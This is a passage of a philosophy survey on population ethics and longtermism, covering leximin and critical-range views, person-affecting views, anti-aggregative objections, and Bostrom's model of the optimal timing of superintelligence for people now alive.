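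### A view on which no future is good enough

The other riskless results don't extend to extinction, because at least one view satisfies all their principles but never ranks a great future above No Future. This view gives absolute priority to the worst off. When two outcomes have equally many people, it applies a rule economists call leximin, which compares the worst-off person in each, then the next worst-off if those two are tied, and so on. When one outcome has fewer people, the view first adds imaginary people to it until the numbers match, all at a fixed, high level, which we set at 1, the level of a great life.

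No Future in the three-person case then becomes (1, 1, 1), which is better than (0, 1, 1) because its worst-off member is at 1 instead of 0. This is true even if the future people have lives at level 1,000 or there are a trillion of them, since Priya is still at 0. More generally, if the worst-off person alive is below level 1 and a policy makes that person even worse off, no future can make up for it.

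The view also satisfies every principle in the Anonymity and comparability proofs:

- **Anonymity:** only the well-being levels matter, not who has them.
- **Same-Person Pareto:** if someone gains and nobody loses, the two lists of levels, in order from worst to best, first differ at a place where the new list is higher.
- **Transitivity:** we can fill any three outcomes up to the same size and compare them all by leximin. Filling them further never changes the order.
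- **Same-Number Comparability:** leximin can rank any two lists of the same length.
- **Benign Excellent Addition:** a new person at level 1 takes a place that an imaginary person at level 1 would otherwise have filled, so adding them changes nothing.

If lives are either okay or great, the view simply ranks outcomes by how few okay lives they contain:

| Outcome | Okay lives | Rank |
|---|---|---|
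| No Future, with 8 billion people alive now | 0 | 1 |
| Okay Present, Great Future | 8 billion | 2 |
| Great Present, Okay Future, with 80 billion future people | 80 billion | 3 |

So someone who holds this view agrees with Wilkinson that a great future is better than an okay one, but thinks that no future is better than either. On this view, delayed extinction can also fall outside the proofs. If only 3 billion more people will ever be born and they all have okay lives, Great Present contains 3 billion okay lives and Great Future still contains 8 billion.

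Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) already describe this rule in *Leximin population ethics*, where they call it Critical-Level Leximin. They derive rules of this kind from axioms that include Hammond Equity. Under Hammond Equity, an outcome gets better when a worse-off person gains and a better-off person loses, as long as the second person remains better off than the first. They also assume that the well-being of people who are already dead doesn't affect the ranking. Arlegi Pérez, Ballester Oyarzun and Nieto Vázquez (2000), in *Variable population egalitarian ethics and the critical-level*, discuss a similar rule that completes the smaller population before applying leximin.

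The fixed level is essential to the counterexample. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, describes a rule that instead fills the empty places with the highest level in the smaller population. This rule also ranks No Future above (0, 1, 1), but it violates Benign Excellent Addition if people can be better off than the excellent level. For example, if the excellent level is 10, we could have two people at 5 and 100, then raise the second to 101 and add a person at 10. The rule fills the empty place in the original population with 100, and ranks the resulting (5, 100, 100) above the new outcome, (5, 10, 101).

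### How believable the counterexample is

Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, derives a view that sounds extreme, something close to absolute priority for the worst off, from a principle that many critics of longtermism would like. Under this principle, which he calls "Limited sacrifice for the rich future", if the worst-off person would lose at least some given amount, such as 10 units, there is a gain so small that no number of better-off people receiving it can justify the loss. For example, a thousandth of a unit each might be too little, even for a trillion people.

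Zuber combines this with two assumptions. The first is that it doesn't matter who has which level of wellbeing, and that gains for everyone make an outcome better. The second is that if a change is better for each of two groups, it is better for both together. It follows that, of two outcomes with the same number of people, the better one is always the one whose worst-off person is better off. A critic who only wanted to stop an endless series of trivial gains from outweighing the present may therefore have to give the worst off absolute priority.

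Zuber himself thinks the existing ways of extending leximin to populations of different sizes have serious drawbacks. If the fixed level is 10, Critical-Level Leximin ranks ten billion people at level 1,000 below ten billion and one people at level 10.1. It adds an imaginary person at level 10 to the smaller population to make the sizes equal, then compares the worst-off person in each, who are at 10 and 10.1.

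The most important drawback here is what the view implies for people alive now. Suppose the fixed level is 10, and that if humanity survives, everyone now alive has a life at 8, followed by a trillion people at 100 and one person at 2. Extinction would kill everyone alive and reduce their lifetime well-being to 3. On this view, extinction is better, because the worst-off person is then at 3 instead of 2. Most critics of longtermism want to protect people alive now from having to make sacrifices for future people, so they would hardly accept killing everyone to prevent one mediocre life.

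Concern for the worst off doesn't have to favour extinction. Zuber's own proposal multiplies the well-being of the worst-off person, if positive, by a weight that may rise with population size. Suppose a neutral life is at 0, an okay life at 5 and a great life at 10, and the weight is 1 for one person and 3 for a hundred. Then a great life for Priya followed by nobody is worth 10, while an okay life for her followed by 99 great ones is worth 15. The proposal avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only for suitable weights, and it violates Same-Person Pareto because it ignores gains to anyone but the worst off.

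The counterexample is hard to accept, but it shows that the principles in these proofs don't imply that any future is better than none, so a longtermist who wants that conclusion must add a premise.

### What separability adds

Prospect Separability is a good candidate. Prospect Separability, Anonymity and Solipsist's Pareto together imply that the value of an outcome is a sum of the values of the lives in it, but they leave open whether a good life has positive value. Benign Excellent Addition nearly settles this. Let level 1 be the excellent level in that principle, and suppose that people can be better off than that.

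| | Priya | Gus | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | – |
| After | 0 | 1.01 | 1 |
| After, with Gus's and Gita's levels exchanged | 0 | 1 | 1.01 |

1. Raising Gus from 1 to 1.01 is an improvement. If we also add Gita at 1, Benign Excellent Addition implies that the result is at least as good as what we had before.
2. By Anonymity, we can exchange Gus's and Gita's levels without changing how good the result is.
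3. Gus is now at level 1 both before and after, so by separability we can leave him out. What remains is that Priya together with Gita at 1.01 is at least as good as Priya alone.
4. It would be better still if Gita were at 1.02. So adding a person at 1.02 makes the outcome better.

Wilkinson presents Benign Excellent Addition as uncontroversial and remarks that adding an excellent life might not make the population better. Together with separability and Anonymity, though, his principle implies that adding any life slightly better than excellent does make it better. Someone who is neutral about adding happy people, however happy, must therefore reject one of these principles.

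The argument extends to extinction. Let one unit be the difference in value between a great life and an okay one, and suppose that adding a life at 1.02 is worth a thousandth of a unit. If each of the 8 billion people alive now gives up one unit, more than 8 trillion such lives outweigh the loss. For a 1 in 1,000 chance of that future, the number rises to more than 8 quadrillion. With a wide enough background of unaffected value, the gamble then stochastically dominates the sure gain for the present, as in Wilkinson's proof. This still holds if losing the gamble means that nobody is born after us, because separability and Stochastic Dominance don't require the same people to exist in every outcome.

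This step assumes that enough good lives can outweigh any finite loss, but the additivity proof doesn't guarantee this. Wilkinson notes in an appendix that the values in the sum need not behave like ordinary numbers. One can be so small compared with another that no multiple of it is as large. Under Critical-Level Leximin, for example, a life slightly above the fixed level adds some value, but no number of such lives can outweigh a loss that takes someone below that level.

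The rule also extends to risk without violating Wilkinson's other premises. If there are finitely many possible well-being levels, we can compare prospects by the expected number of people at the lowest level, then by the expected number at the next lowest, and so on, as leximin does. This ranking satisfies both Stochastic Dominance and Prospect Separability as long as the expected numbers are finite.

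Wilkinson's original proof didn't need the assumption, because it compared losses and gains of the same kind. Each present person's life went from great to okay, and each future person's went from okay to great. When the alternative is extinction, the future people's gain is having an excellent life rather than never existing. Even if losses and gains between okay and great can outweigh each other, a further argument is needed to show that enough additional lives can outweigh the present people's loss.

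### Perfect lives that add nothing

A critic who accepts that enough good lives can outweigh any finite loss has one way left to keep all the other principles. The argument about Gus and Gita needed levels above the excellent one, and there are none if an excellent life is the best possible. The critic can then say that the best possible life has a value of exactly zero and every other life has a negative value. A perfect life's value can't be below zero, because adding one would then cancel a small enough improvement, which violates Benign Excellent Addition. If it were above zero, enough perfect lives would outweigh any loss to the present.

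The resulting view ranks outcomes by how far people fall short of perfection. If the best possible life is at level 10, someone at 9 contributes −1 and someone at 3 contributes −7. Future lives can never make up for a loss to the present, because each contributes at most zero.

If survival means that ten people now alive have lives at level 8 and ninety later people have lives at level 9, their shortfalls add up to 110. If a catastrophe kills the ten people, leaving them with lives at level 3, and nobody comes after them, the shortfalls add up to 70. The view therefore favours the catastrophe, even though the later people would have had nearly perfect lives. David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people, might be comfortable with a similar view, but it doesn't suit someone who only wanted to put people alive now first.

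There is plausibly a limit to how good a life can be, but the critic also needs the claim that adding a person whose life includes a single avoidable headache makes the world worse. The intuition of neutrality doesn't support that claim, because it allows adding people at a range of wellbeing levels without making the world worse.

### "At least as good" and "no worse"

A critic may instead reject Benign Excellent Addition on the ground that outcomes with different numbers of people are incomparable. Wilkinson tries to anticipate this objection in a footnote. He claims that the proof from Same-Number Comparability needs only a weaker principle, that if we improve an outcome and add an excellent life, the result is *no worse* than the original. This principle could hold even if the two outcomes were incomparable.

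The weaker principle isn't enough for the conclusion that the larger great future is better. One counterexample is a critical-range view with no upper limit, whose range includes every critical level *q* from zero upwards. Here is the comparison between Great Present and the larger great future:

| | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 | 1 | 3 |
| *q* = 2 | −5 | −5 |
| *q* = 3 | −8 | −9 |

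The great future does better when *q* is 0 and worse when *q* is 3, so the outcomes are incomparable. Making the future people better off, or adding more of them, doesn't change this, because as long as the great future contains more people, a high enough *q* makes it worth less. Yet the view satisfies all the principles in the footnote's version of the proof. It ranks populations of the same size by their totals, so it satisfies Same-Number Comparability and Same-Person Pareto. It is transitive, and adding an excellent life to an improvement never makes the outcome worse, because the result does better when *q* is 0.

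Bader's view that populations of different sizes are always incomparable is another counterexample. On this view, making an improvement and adding an excellent life never makes the outcome worse, but a larger great future is never better than Great Present. This counterexample matters more than the unlimited range because Bader defends his view at length for reasons unrelated to longtermism.

The weaker principle does support a weaker conclusion, that Great Present isn't better than the larger great future. The intermediate outcome with Gita at 0.5 is better than Great Present, so if Great Present were better than the larger great future, the intermediate outcome would be too, by transitivity. The weaker principle rules that out. The footnote therefore still counts against critics who say that helping people alive now is better, but not against those who only deny that helping the future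 is better.

To rule out an unlimited range, we need an assumption like the one Bossert and colleagues call "existence of comparable pairs". Part of it is that, for any population, adding a person at some high enough level of wellbeing gives an outcome at least as good as the original. They show that if there are at least two critical levels, a transitive ranking and a mild monotonicity condition make those levels form an unbroken range. But they need the comparable-pairs assumption to show that the range has limits. The part of that assumption that sets the upper limit is very close to Benign Excellent Addition, so a critic who believes in an unlimited range will reject both.

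Rejecting them has implausible consequences, though. Thornley objected to critical ranges because enough additional happy lives could stop a population of wonderful lives from being better than a population of awful ones. Without an upper limit, one additional happy life is enough. If we raise ten people from −100 to 100 and add one person at 50, the new outcome isn't better than the old one, because it does worse for any *q* above 2,050. Bader's view gives the same result without using *q*, because the number of people has changed. A critic who accepts this can dismiss the far future, but must also deny that ending the misery of everyone alive is an improvement if one additional happy child is born as a result.

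### Which results cover an empty future

The table lists what a critic must reject in each case. "Riskless ranking" is the claim that the larger great future is better than the outcome that favours people alive now. In the last column, that outcome is No Future, and in the results about risk, failure also means that nobody comes after us.

| Result | To resist it, reject at least one of these | Does it cover an empty future? |
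|---|---|---|
| Better on total, average and equality | Average-Total-Equality Dominance | Yes, if lives so far are unequal and future lives can be better than their average |
| The same lives in a different order | Anonymity, Same-Person Pareto, transitivity, Benign Excellent Addition | No |
| Comparability | Same-Number Comparability, Same-Person Pareto, transitivity, Benign Excellent Addition | No |
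| Lowering the probability step by step | The riskless ranking, transitivity, the denial of Timidity | Only for someone who already ranks the great future above No Future |
| The future people's own interests | The riskless ranking, transitivity, Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto, the denial of Personal Timidity | No, because the future people don't exist if the attempt fails |
| Separability | Anonymity, Prospect Separability, Solipsist's Pareto, Stochastic Dominance, transitivity, Benign Excellent Addition | Yes, if lives can be better than excellent and enough good lives can outweigh any finite loss |

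## Views that make value depend on the options or limit adding up claims

All of these results assume that outcomes have a single ranking from better to worse. Wilkinson uses one relation, "at least as good as", to compare both riskless outcomes and risky options, and how two outcomes compare never depends on what else we could have chosen. Many philosophers with person-affecting views reject this framework. They ask what we may choose from a given set of options, and let the answer change when the set does. Others accept the ranking but deny that we should always choose the best outcome, especially when it is best only because a huge number of people each have a very weak claim. Both groups can decline to prioritize the far future without rejecting Anonymity, Stochastic Dominance or any other premise in the table.

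### When a third option changes what we may do

The philosopher Michael McDermott proposed a simple view of this kind, the harm minimization view, in 1982. As Thomas (2019) explains in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, an option harms a person who exists in it if they could have been better off under another available option, and the size of the harm is the largest such difference. A miserable life counts as a harm if the person would not have existed under another option, but people who never exist suffer no harm. On this view, we should choose the option with the least total harm.

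The three outcomes in Wilkinson's comparability proof, where each pair has one person in common, show what this achieves.

| Available options | Harm in Great Present | Harm in Great Future | Harm in Third Outcome | We may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Present, Great Future | 0 | 1 (Priya) | – | Great Present |
| Great Future, Third Outcome | – | 0 | 1 (Gus) | Great Future |
| Third Outcome, Great Present | 1 (Frank) | – | 0 | Third Outcome |
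| All three | 1 (Frank) | 1 (Priya) | 1 (Gus) | Any of them |

The first three rows are consistent as claims about what we may choose from each pair, though they would form a cycle if they were claims about which outcome is better. The last row gives a sensible answer when all three outcomes are available, but that answer no longer favours Great Present. Real decisions involve far more than two options, so a critic who wins the argument about Priya when there are only two can't conclude that this view would put present people first in practice.

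### Amy, Bobby or both

Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that every person-affecting view faces problems. He counts a view as person-affecting if it permits but never requires us to create people with good lives when nothing else is at stake. Suppose we must create either Amy, with a barely good life at level 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at level 100. Narrow views permit us to create Amy, while wide views require us to create Bobby.

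The case he calls Expanded Non-Identity adds a third option:

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | – |
| Bobby alone | – | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Narrow views permit either of the first two options when there are no others. Once we can also create both people, Thornley thinks anything a narrow view could imply is implausible:

- We may still create Amy alone. But creating both would be better for Amy, give Bobby a good life and leave the two of them equally well off.
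- We may create both. But this lowers Bobby from 100 to 10 just so that Amy can have a mediocre life. Even total utilitarianism forbids it, since the total falls from 100 to 20.
- We may create only Bobby. But then adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares the last pattern to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter told him there was also cherry.

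Someone who would still permit creating Amy alone can reply that creating both harms Bobby, who could have existed at 100. Thornley answers that this is harm only in a technical sense. If you could give a stranger nothing, £10 or £11, you "harm" them in that sense by giving them £10. That harm is a reason to give £11, but not to give nothing. Likewise, Bobby's complaint is a reason to create him at 100, but not to leave him out and create Amy at 1.

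Creating only Bobby seems right, and Thornley agrees, so defenders of narrow views will probably want to explain away the Morgenbesser pattern. They could say that creating Amy at level 1 is now wrong because it harms her when she could have been at 10. But then they tell us, for Amy's sake, to choose an option in which she never exists. The same reasoning would also rule out having twins. Suppose parents can have no children, twins with the first at 99 and the second at 100, or the same twins with those levels swapped. If they have the twins, one of them could have been slightly better off. If this counts against having them and their good lives don't count in favour, the parents should have no children.

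Defenders can also say that they already expected what is permissible to depend on the available options. Thornley replies that the usual examples of this are less strange. Suppose mint chocolate chip ice cream is better than mint, and neither is comparable to pistachio. Adding mint chocolate chip to the menu makes choosing mint a mistake, because something better is now available. In Expanded Non-Identity, the added option is itself wrong to choose. It is hard to explain why adding such an option should change which other options are permissible, though the result isn't absurd on its face.

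### Two levers

Wide views avoid that problem because they require us to create Bobby from the start. For these views, Thornley uses a case with two levers. Amy will exist at level 1 only if we pull the left lever, and Bobby will exist at level 100 unless we pull the right one.

If someone has tied the levers together, we can only pull both, which creates Amy alone, or pull neither, which creates Bobby alone. Wide views imply that pulling both is wrong. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, the levers are separate, and we make a final decision about the left one before deciding about the right one. Thornley then argues as follows:

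1. Pulling both levers is still wrong, since it has the same result as before.
2. Pulling the left lever isn't wrong by itself. It gives Amy a good life and leaves us free to create Bobby as well. So once we have pulled it, it must be wrong to pull the right one.
3. Whether it is wrong to pull the right lever doesn't depend on what we did earlier. So it is wrong even if we never created Amy.

It follows that we must always create Bobby, which contradicts the idea that we are never required to create happy people. A defender of a wide view therefore has to reject one of the three steps.

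Defenders of wide views could reject the first step by arguing that separating the levers makes it permissible to create Amy alone, because it adds the options of creating both people and creating neither. But most parents who could have a worse-off child now or a better-off child later could also have both or neither. A wide view that permits creating Amy alone in the two-lever case will therefore also permit having the worse-off child, which is the verdict wide views were meant to avoid.

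If we reject the second step, it is wrong to create Amy whenever we might later create someone better off. This is harder to believe if Amy would be at 99. Prospective parents would have to wait until they could give a child the best life they would ever be able to give. It doesn't help much to say that creating Amy is wrong only if we intend not to create Bobby, because that intention isn't bad on a person-affecting view.

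The remaining reply is that our earlier choice matters. If a friend asked whether to have a child, our answer would then depend on her past decisions. She must have the child if she already has one who is worse off than the new one would be, but she must not if she once decided against a child who would have been better off, however wonderful the new child's life would be. Past choices can create duties, as when we make a promise, but a promise is owed to somebody, whereas Amy already exists and gains nothing if we create Bobby, and Bobby's life would be the same whatever we did about Amy.

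Wide views already favour Great Future over Great Present, so a critic who wants to put the present first in that comparison needs a narrow view and has to answer Expanded Non-Identity. Both wide and narrow views deny that we must create happy people, so critics can use either to dismiss the loss of future generations, but they face a different part of the dilemma with each.

Thornley thinks that if person-affecting views are false, we should plausibly do more to prevent extinction, since many of the remaining views count happy future generations in favour of survival. One exception is the view that measures how far lives fall short of perfection. It implies that creating a happy person is wrong unless her life is perfect, so it isn't person-affecting in Thornley's sense, and it favours extinction.

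### Splitting Anna

In his paper on fission, Thornley argues that person-affecting views lose most of their appeal once we imagine people dividing. In his example, surgeons split Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body. Both resulting people, Lefty and Righty, have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness continues into each.

| | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
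| No split | 80 | – | – |
| Split | 70 before the operation | 100 | 100 |

If Lefty and Righty are additional people, many person-affecting views imply that we should not operate, because Anna gets only 70 and the happiness of additional people gives us no reason to create them. Yet the operation seems good for her. If only the left half of her brain survived, she would have 70 followed by 100 more, and it is hard to see how the survival of the other half could make this worse.

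Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight each gives the right answer here, but not if Anna has 10 before the operation and they have 60 each. The weighted total is then 70, less than the 80 she would have without the split. Thornley argues that the split would still be better for Anna. She would gain if she had 10 followed by a single continuation at 90. Adding a second continuation at 10 wouldn't make her worse off, and giving both continuations 60 instead would be an improvement.

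The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty in full, as a continuation of Anna, but this brings back the problems of total utilitarianism. If people reproduced by splitting, like amoebae, a person-affecting view that adds up well-being and maximizes its expected value could require everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living for a less than one-in-a-million chance of a long future. Thornley finds this about as implausible as the same demand in a world of ordinary births.

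A defender can reply that in the world of amoebae we would be gambling for our own sake, since the people of the far future would continue our own lives. Thornley admits that his only answer to this is his judgement that it makes little difference. Many people will think it matters a great deal whether a sacrifice is for oneself or for strangers, so this argument is weaker than the one about Amy and Bobby, which doesn't depend on unusual biology.

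### The asymmetry under uncertainty

The choices about Amy and Bobby involve no risk, but any real policy about extinction does. Thomas sets out to build complete theories of the procreation asymmetry that also work under uncertainty. The asymmetry is the view that we should avoid creating miserable people but needn't create happy ones.

Simply minimizing expected harm doesn't work. Suppose Eve will have a wonderful life if a coin lands heads or tails and a slightly bad one if it lands on its edge. Creating her carries some expected harm and not creating her carries none, so on this view we must not create her, or any other child. The view has a similar problem without risk. If we can create two people at level 10 and one at −1, it implies that we shouldn't, because only the bad life counts. Since any long future will contain some bad lives, the view strongly favours extinction.

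Thomas's remedy lets good lives offset the considerations against an option but never outweigh them. If those considerations add up to −1 and the good new lives add up to 20, the result is 0, not 19. We may then create the three people, but we don't have to.

Thomas leaves open whether good new lives can also offset harm to people who exist anyway. Suppose Adam can live alone at welfare level 10, or at level 9 with two new people who are also at 9. On what he calls a soft theory, the new lives' 18 units of welfare offset Adam's loss of 1, so either choice is permissible. On a hard theory, nothing offsets Adam's loss, so we must not create the new people. Combining the distinction between soft and hard theories with the one between narrow and wide views gives four theories.

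To extend them to risky choices, Thomas uses three principles:

- Two choices call for the same decision if each person faces the same chances of the same combinations of well-being levels across the options.
- They also call for the same decision if, however the uncertainty resolves, the same number of people face each combination, whoever those people are.
- Multiplying the number of people in every position by the same amount changes nothing.

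He proves that, given these principles, what we may do in riskless cases determines what we may do in risky ones. For example, creating two people at 10 and one at −1 calls for the same decision as creating one person with a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of −1. The principle about numbers implies that we can let chance decide which of the three gets the bad life. Each then faces the same gamble, so we can treat the three as copies of one person. The principles are closely related to Anonymity and ex ante Pareto, and egalitarians may reject them for the same reasons.

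The narrow, hard theory can also produce cycles. Suppose we can choose Adam alone at 100, Adam and two new people all at 105, or Adam at 95 with the same two people at 125. On this theory, we should choose the second over the first because Adam gains 5, the third over the second because the total for the same three people rises by 30, and the first over the third because Adam gains 5.

Thomas borrows a solution from voting theory, where majorities can prefer candidates in a cycle. One option defeats another if a chain of such reasons leads to it from the other, and every chain leading back contains a reason weaker than every reason in the first chain. The third option defeats the second because a reason of strength 30 leads from the second to the third, while the only chain back contains reasons of strength 5. The second option is therefore impermissible. The first and third remain permissible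 because neither defeats the other.

### What the four theories imply about the long run

Thomas then compares three policies. The first, the status quo, will probably lead to a great future, but has small and equal chances of leading to extinction or a drab future. The drab future contains as many people as the great one, but their lives are on average barely worth living. The second policy replaces the possible extinction with a great future, at some cost to present people. The third replaces the possible drab future with a great one, at the same cost. Thomas assumes that both improvements have the same expected total well-being and are worth their cost on the total view. He also assumes that the drab future contains many bad lives, enough for their expected badness to exceed the cost.

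The two soft theories permit us either to improve the drab future or to reduce the risk of extinction, while the two hard ones require us to improve the drab future. None of the four permits the status quo, and none requires us to reduce the risk of extinction. Thomas finds it especially surprising that the narrow, soft theory rules out the status quo, since that theory seems the most permissive of the four.

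This result depends largely on the bad lives. If the drab future contained only mediocre lives, the narrow, soft theory would permit the status quo and the narrow, hard theory would require it. Wilkinson's comparison between okay and great futures contains no bad lives, so a critic with a narrow, hard view can still insist on Great Present there. But that critic must accept large sacrifices to prevent a future with enough misery. Thomas also mentions a version of the narrow, hard theory that lets good lives offset bad ones within the same future. This version requires the status quo even in his original example, but he tentatively rejects it.

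Hard theories face a further problem when only extinction is at stake. In Thornley's example, everyone now alive will have a wonderful life, but nobody will come after us unless one person accepts the small pain of a scratched finger. Setting aside values such as Frick's, a hard theory forbids the scratch, and a soft one allows the person to refuse it, however many wonderful lives depend on it.

Thomas suggests that expected total well-being may still be the right measure of how good an option is, even if we aren't always required to maximize it. Someone who takes this position can accept all of Wilkinson's conclusions about what is better and disagree only about what we must do.

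### Many people with very weak claims

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, offers another way to accept the ranking without acting on it, one that doesn't depend on who exists. She grants that long-term projects usually do far more good in expectation than the alternatives. She also sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes future people have the same kind of claim to our help as people alive now. She objects that each of those claims is extremely weak, and that many weak claims don't always add up to a strong one.

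Suppose a driverless train is about to run over an unconscious man, and a bystander can stop it, which will make all the passengers late. With enough passengers, the total inconvenience might be worse than one death. Even so, most of us think the bystander must stop the train, however many people are on it. (One could instead deny that any amount of lateness is worse than a death, but that would be a claim about the ranking, and Wilkinson's proofs would apply to it.)

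Philosophers who draw this lesson compare people's claims one against another. The strength of a claim depends on how much difference the choice makes to that person. Strict versions of this view never add claims together. Moderate versions, which Curran calls partially aggregative, add up only claims strong enough to be relevant to the competing claim. On a moderate version, saving ten people from quadriplegia can take priority over saving one person from death, but preventing any number of passengers from being late cannot.

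Curran applies these theories to a philanthropist called Arthur, who has two ways to spend his money:

| | Treating ten patients | AI security research |
|---|---|---|
| People who may benefit | 10 | 100 million |
| Each person's risk of death without it | Certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Each person's risk of death with it | Almost none | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Expected lives saved | About 10 | 50 |

The research does five times as much good in expectation. But if claims are judged ex ante, by each person's prospects, each patient has a claim to be saved from almost certain death, while each of the 100 million has a claim to avoid a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of dying. A strict theory therefore favours the patients.

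A moderate theory does too, unless such tiny risks are relevant to a death. Curran tests this with a case in which Harry sees a child choking across a road. There is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he crosses, but he would be wrong to use this as an excuse not to help. If Harry can't put avoiding his own tiny risk ahead of saving the child's life, she argues, then tiny risks to other people aren't relevant to the child's life either.

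The research might seem to do better if we judge it ex post, by how people will actually fare. If each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, we could expect about 100 of them to die without the research and 50 with it. We wouldn't know which 50 people Arthur could save through the research, but they would be real people, and their claims would outweigh those of the ten.

But a catastrophe kills either everyone in the group or no one, so there is no possible outcome in which exactly 50 people die. There are instead 100 million possible claims against death, and we must discount each one to 1/2,000,000 of its full strength, because that is the probability that the research makes the difference. If Arthur neglects the patients, he can't tell them that others would have died in their place, because he is almost certain that nobody would have. Curran concludes that both strict and moderate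 theories favour the patients from this perspective as well.

This objection can stand even if every impossibility result is correct, because those results concern which prospect is better and Curran's conclusion concerns what we ought to do. But it doesn't apply to projects that are likely to succeed, and Curran mentions leaving money in trust as a possible example. It also doesn't always favour present people when their sacrifice is small. If a nicer lunch is worth 0.01 units and each future person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining 100 units, each future person's claim is worth 0.1 units, which outweighs the lunch even when we compare claims one at a time.

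### Discounting later, or adding claims up after all

One reply, which Curran credits to Kacper Kowalczyk, is to discount for probability only after asking whether death by catastrophe is relevant to death by disease, which it obviously is. The 100 million claims would then add up to the equivalent of 50 lives, and Arthur should fund the research.

Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that would save a great many passengers time but pass over an island where one person lives. There is a tiny chance that a plane will fall on the islander. If we judge relevance before discounting, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant to a death, so we could never allow the flights, however small the risk. This seems a good answer, since we accept such risks every day.

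The main reply is that the conclusion gives us a reason to add claims up. The 100 million people in Arthur's case are alive now, so the same reasoning would count against many ordinary precautions, such as protection against natural disasters, whenever the money could save a few identifiable people instead. Curran recognizes this, and says that someone could read her paper as an argument against anti-aggregative theories rather than against longtermism. She still thinks a plausible theory should require us to stop the train and at least allow us to guard against catastrophes, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

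The seriousness of the conflict also depends on whether we assess one donation or a whole programme. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is several per cent, and 20,000 donations like Arthur's would together reduce it by one percentage point. The 100 million people's claims to any single donation are too weak to count, but the whole programme would spare each of them a 1 in 100 chance of death. Most people think we may refuse to run a risk that large to save a stranger, so by Curran's own test, those claims could then be weighed against the patients' claims. The programme would save a million lives in expectation, against 200,000 patients, so a moderate theory could favour it even if it implied that each donor, considered individually, should treat the patients.

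## Advanced AI judged only by the interests of people now alive

In Curran's example, AI security research benefits living people only by lowering their risk of death. Advanced AI itself could also benefit them, by curing diseases or slowing ageing, in which case each year of delay would also lead to deaths. So people who count only those now alive have to compare the danger of building advanced AI with the danger of going without it before concluding that their view favours caution.

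In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop AI far more capable than humans, though he leaves the exact definition of superintelligence open. He counts only the interests of existing people and gives no weight to the lives that extinction would prevent. This departs from his earlier work, which included an estimate, criticized by Thorstad, of how many lives lie ahead. In his 2003 paper on technological delay, he also concluded that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

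Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He thinks building superintelligence is more like dangerous surgery than Russian roulette, to which some writers compare it. The patient he has in mind has severe heart disease and may die during the operation, but will certainly die without it.

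### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average living person has 40 more years, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

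If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

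*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

The limit is lower if superintelligence does less for us. If it extends our remaining 40 years of life to only 60, the limit is 33%. The limit rises to 67% if all 60 years are also twice as good, and to 93% if they are ten times as good.

In these formulas, *x* is the risk that everyone dies, not the risk that people lose control of the AI. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might leave some or all of us alive, so the tolerable risk of misalignment could be higher than the limit on *x*. But the formulas also leave out outcomes worse than death. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several commenters worried about such outcomes, including permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the limit on *x*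 would fall from 97% to about 49%.

### How long to wait

In reality we could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a constant percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the launch takes place after *t* years, average life expectancy is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁,

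where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The expected remaining lifespan of people now alive is highest if advanced AI is launched as soon as the risk that it kills everyone falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch and *r* is the continuous annual rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by a little under two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, each of whom would have had about an 81% chance of a very long life if the launch had gone ahead. The loss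 from those deaths is about as large as the gain from the lower risk.

The table gives the best delay for various starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
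| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right corner, but a commenter noticed that his formula gives 31.4.)

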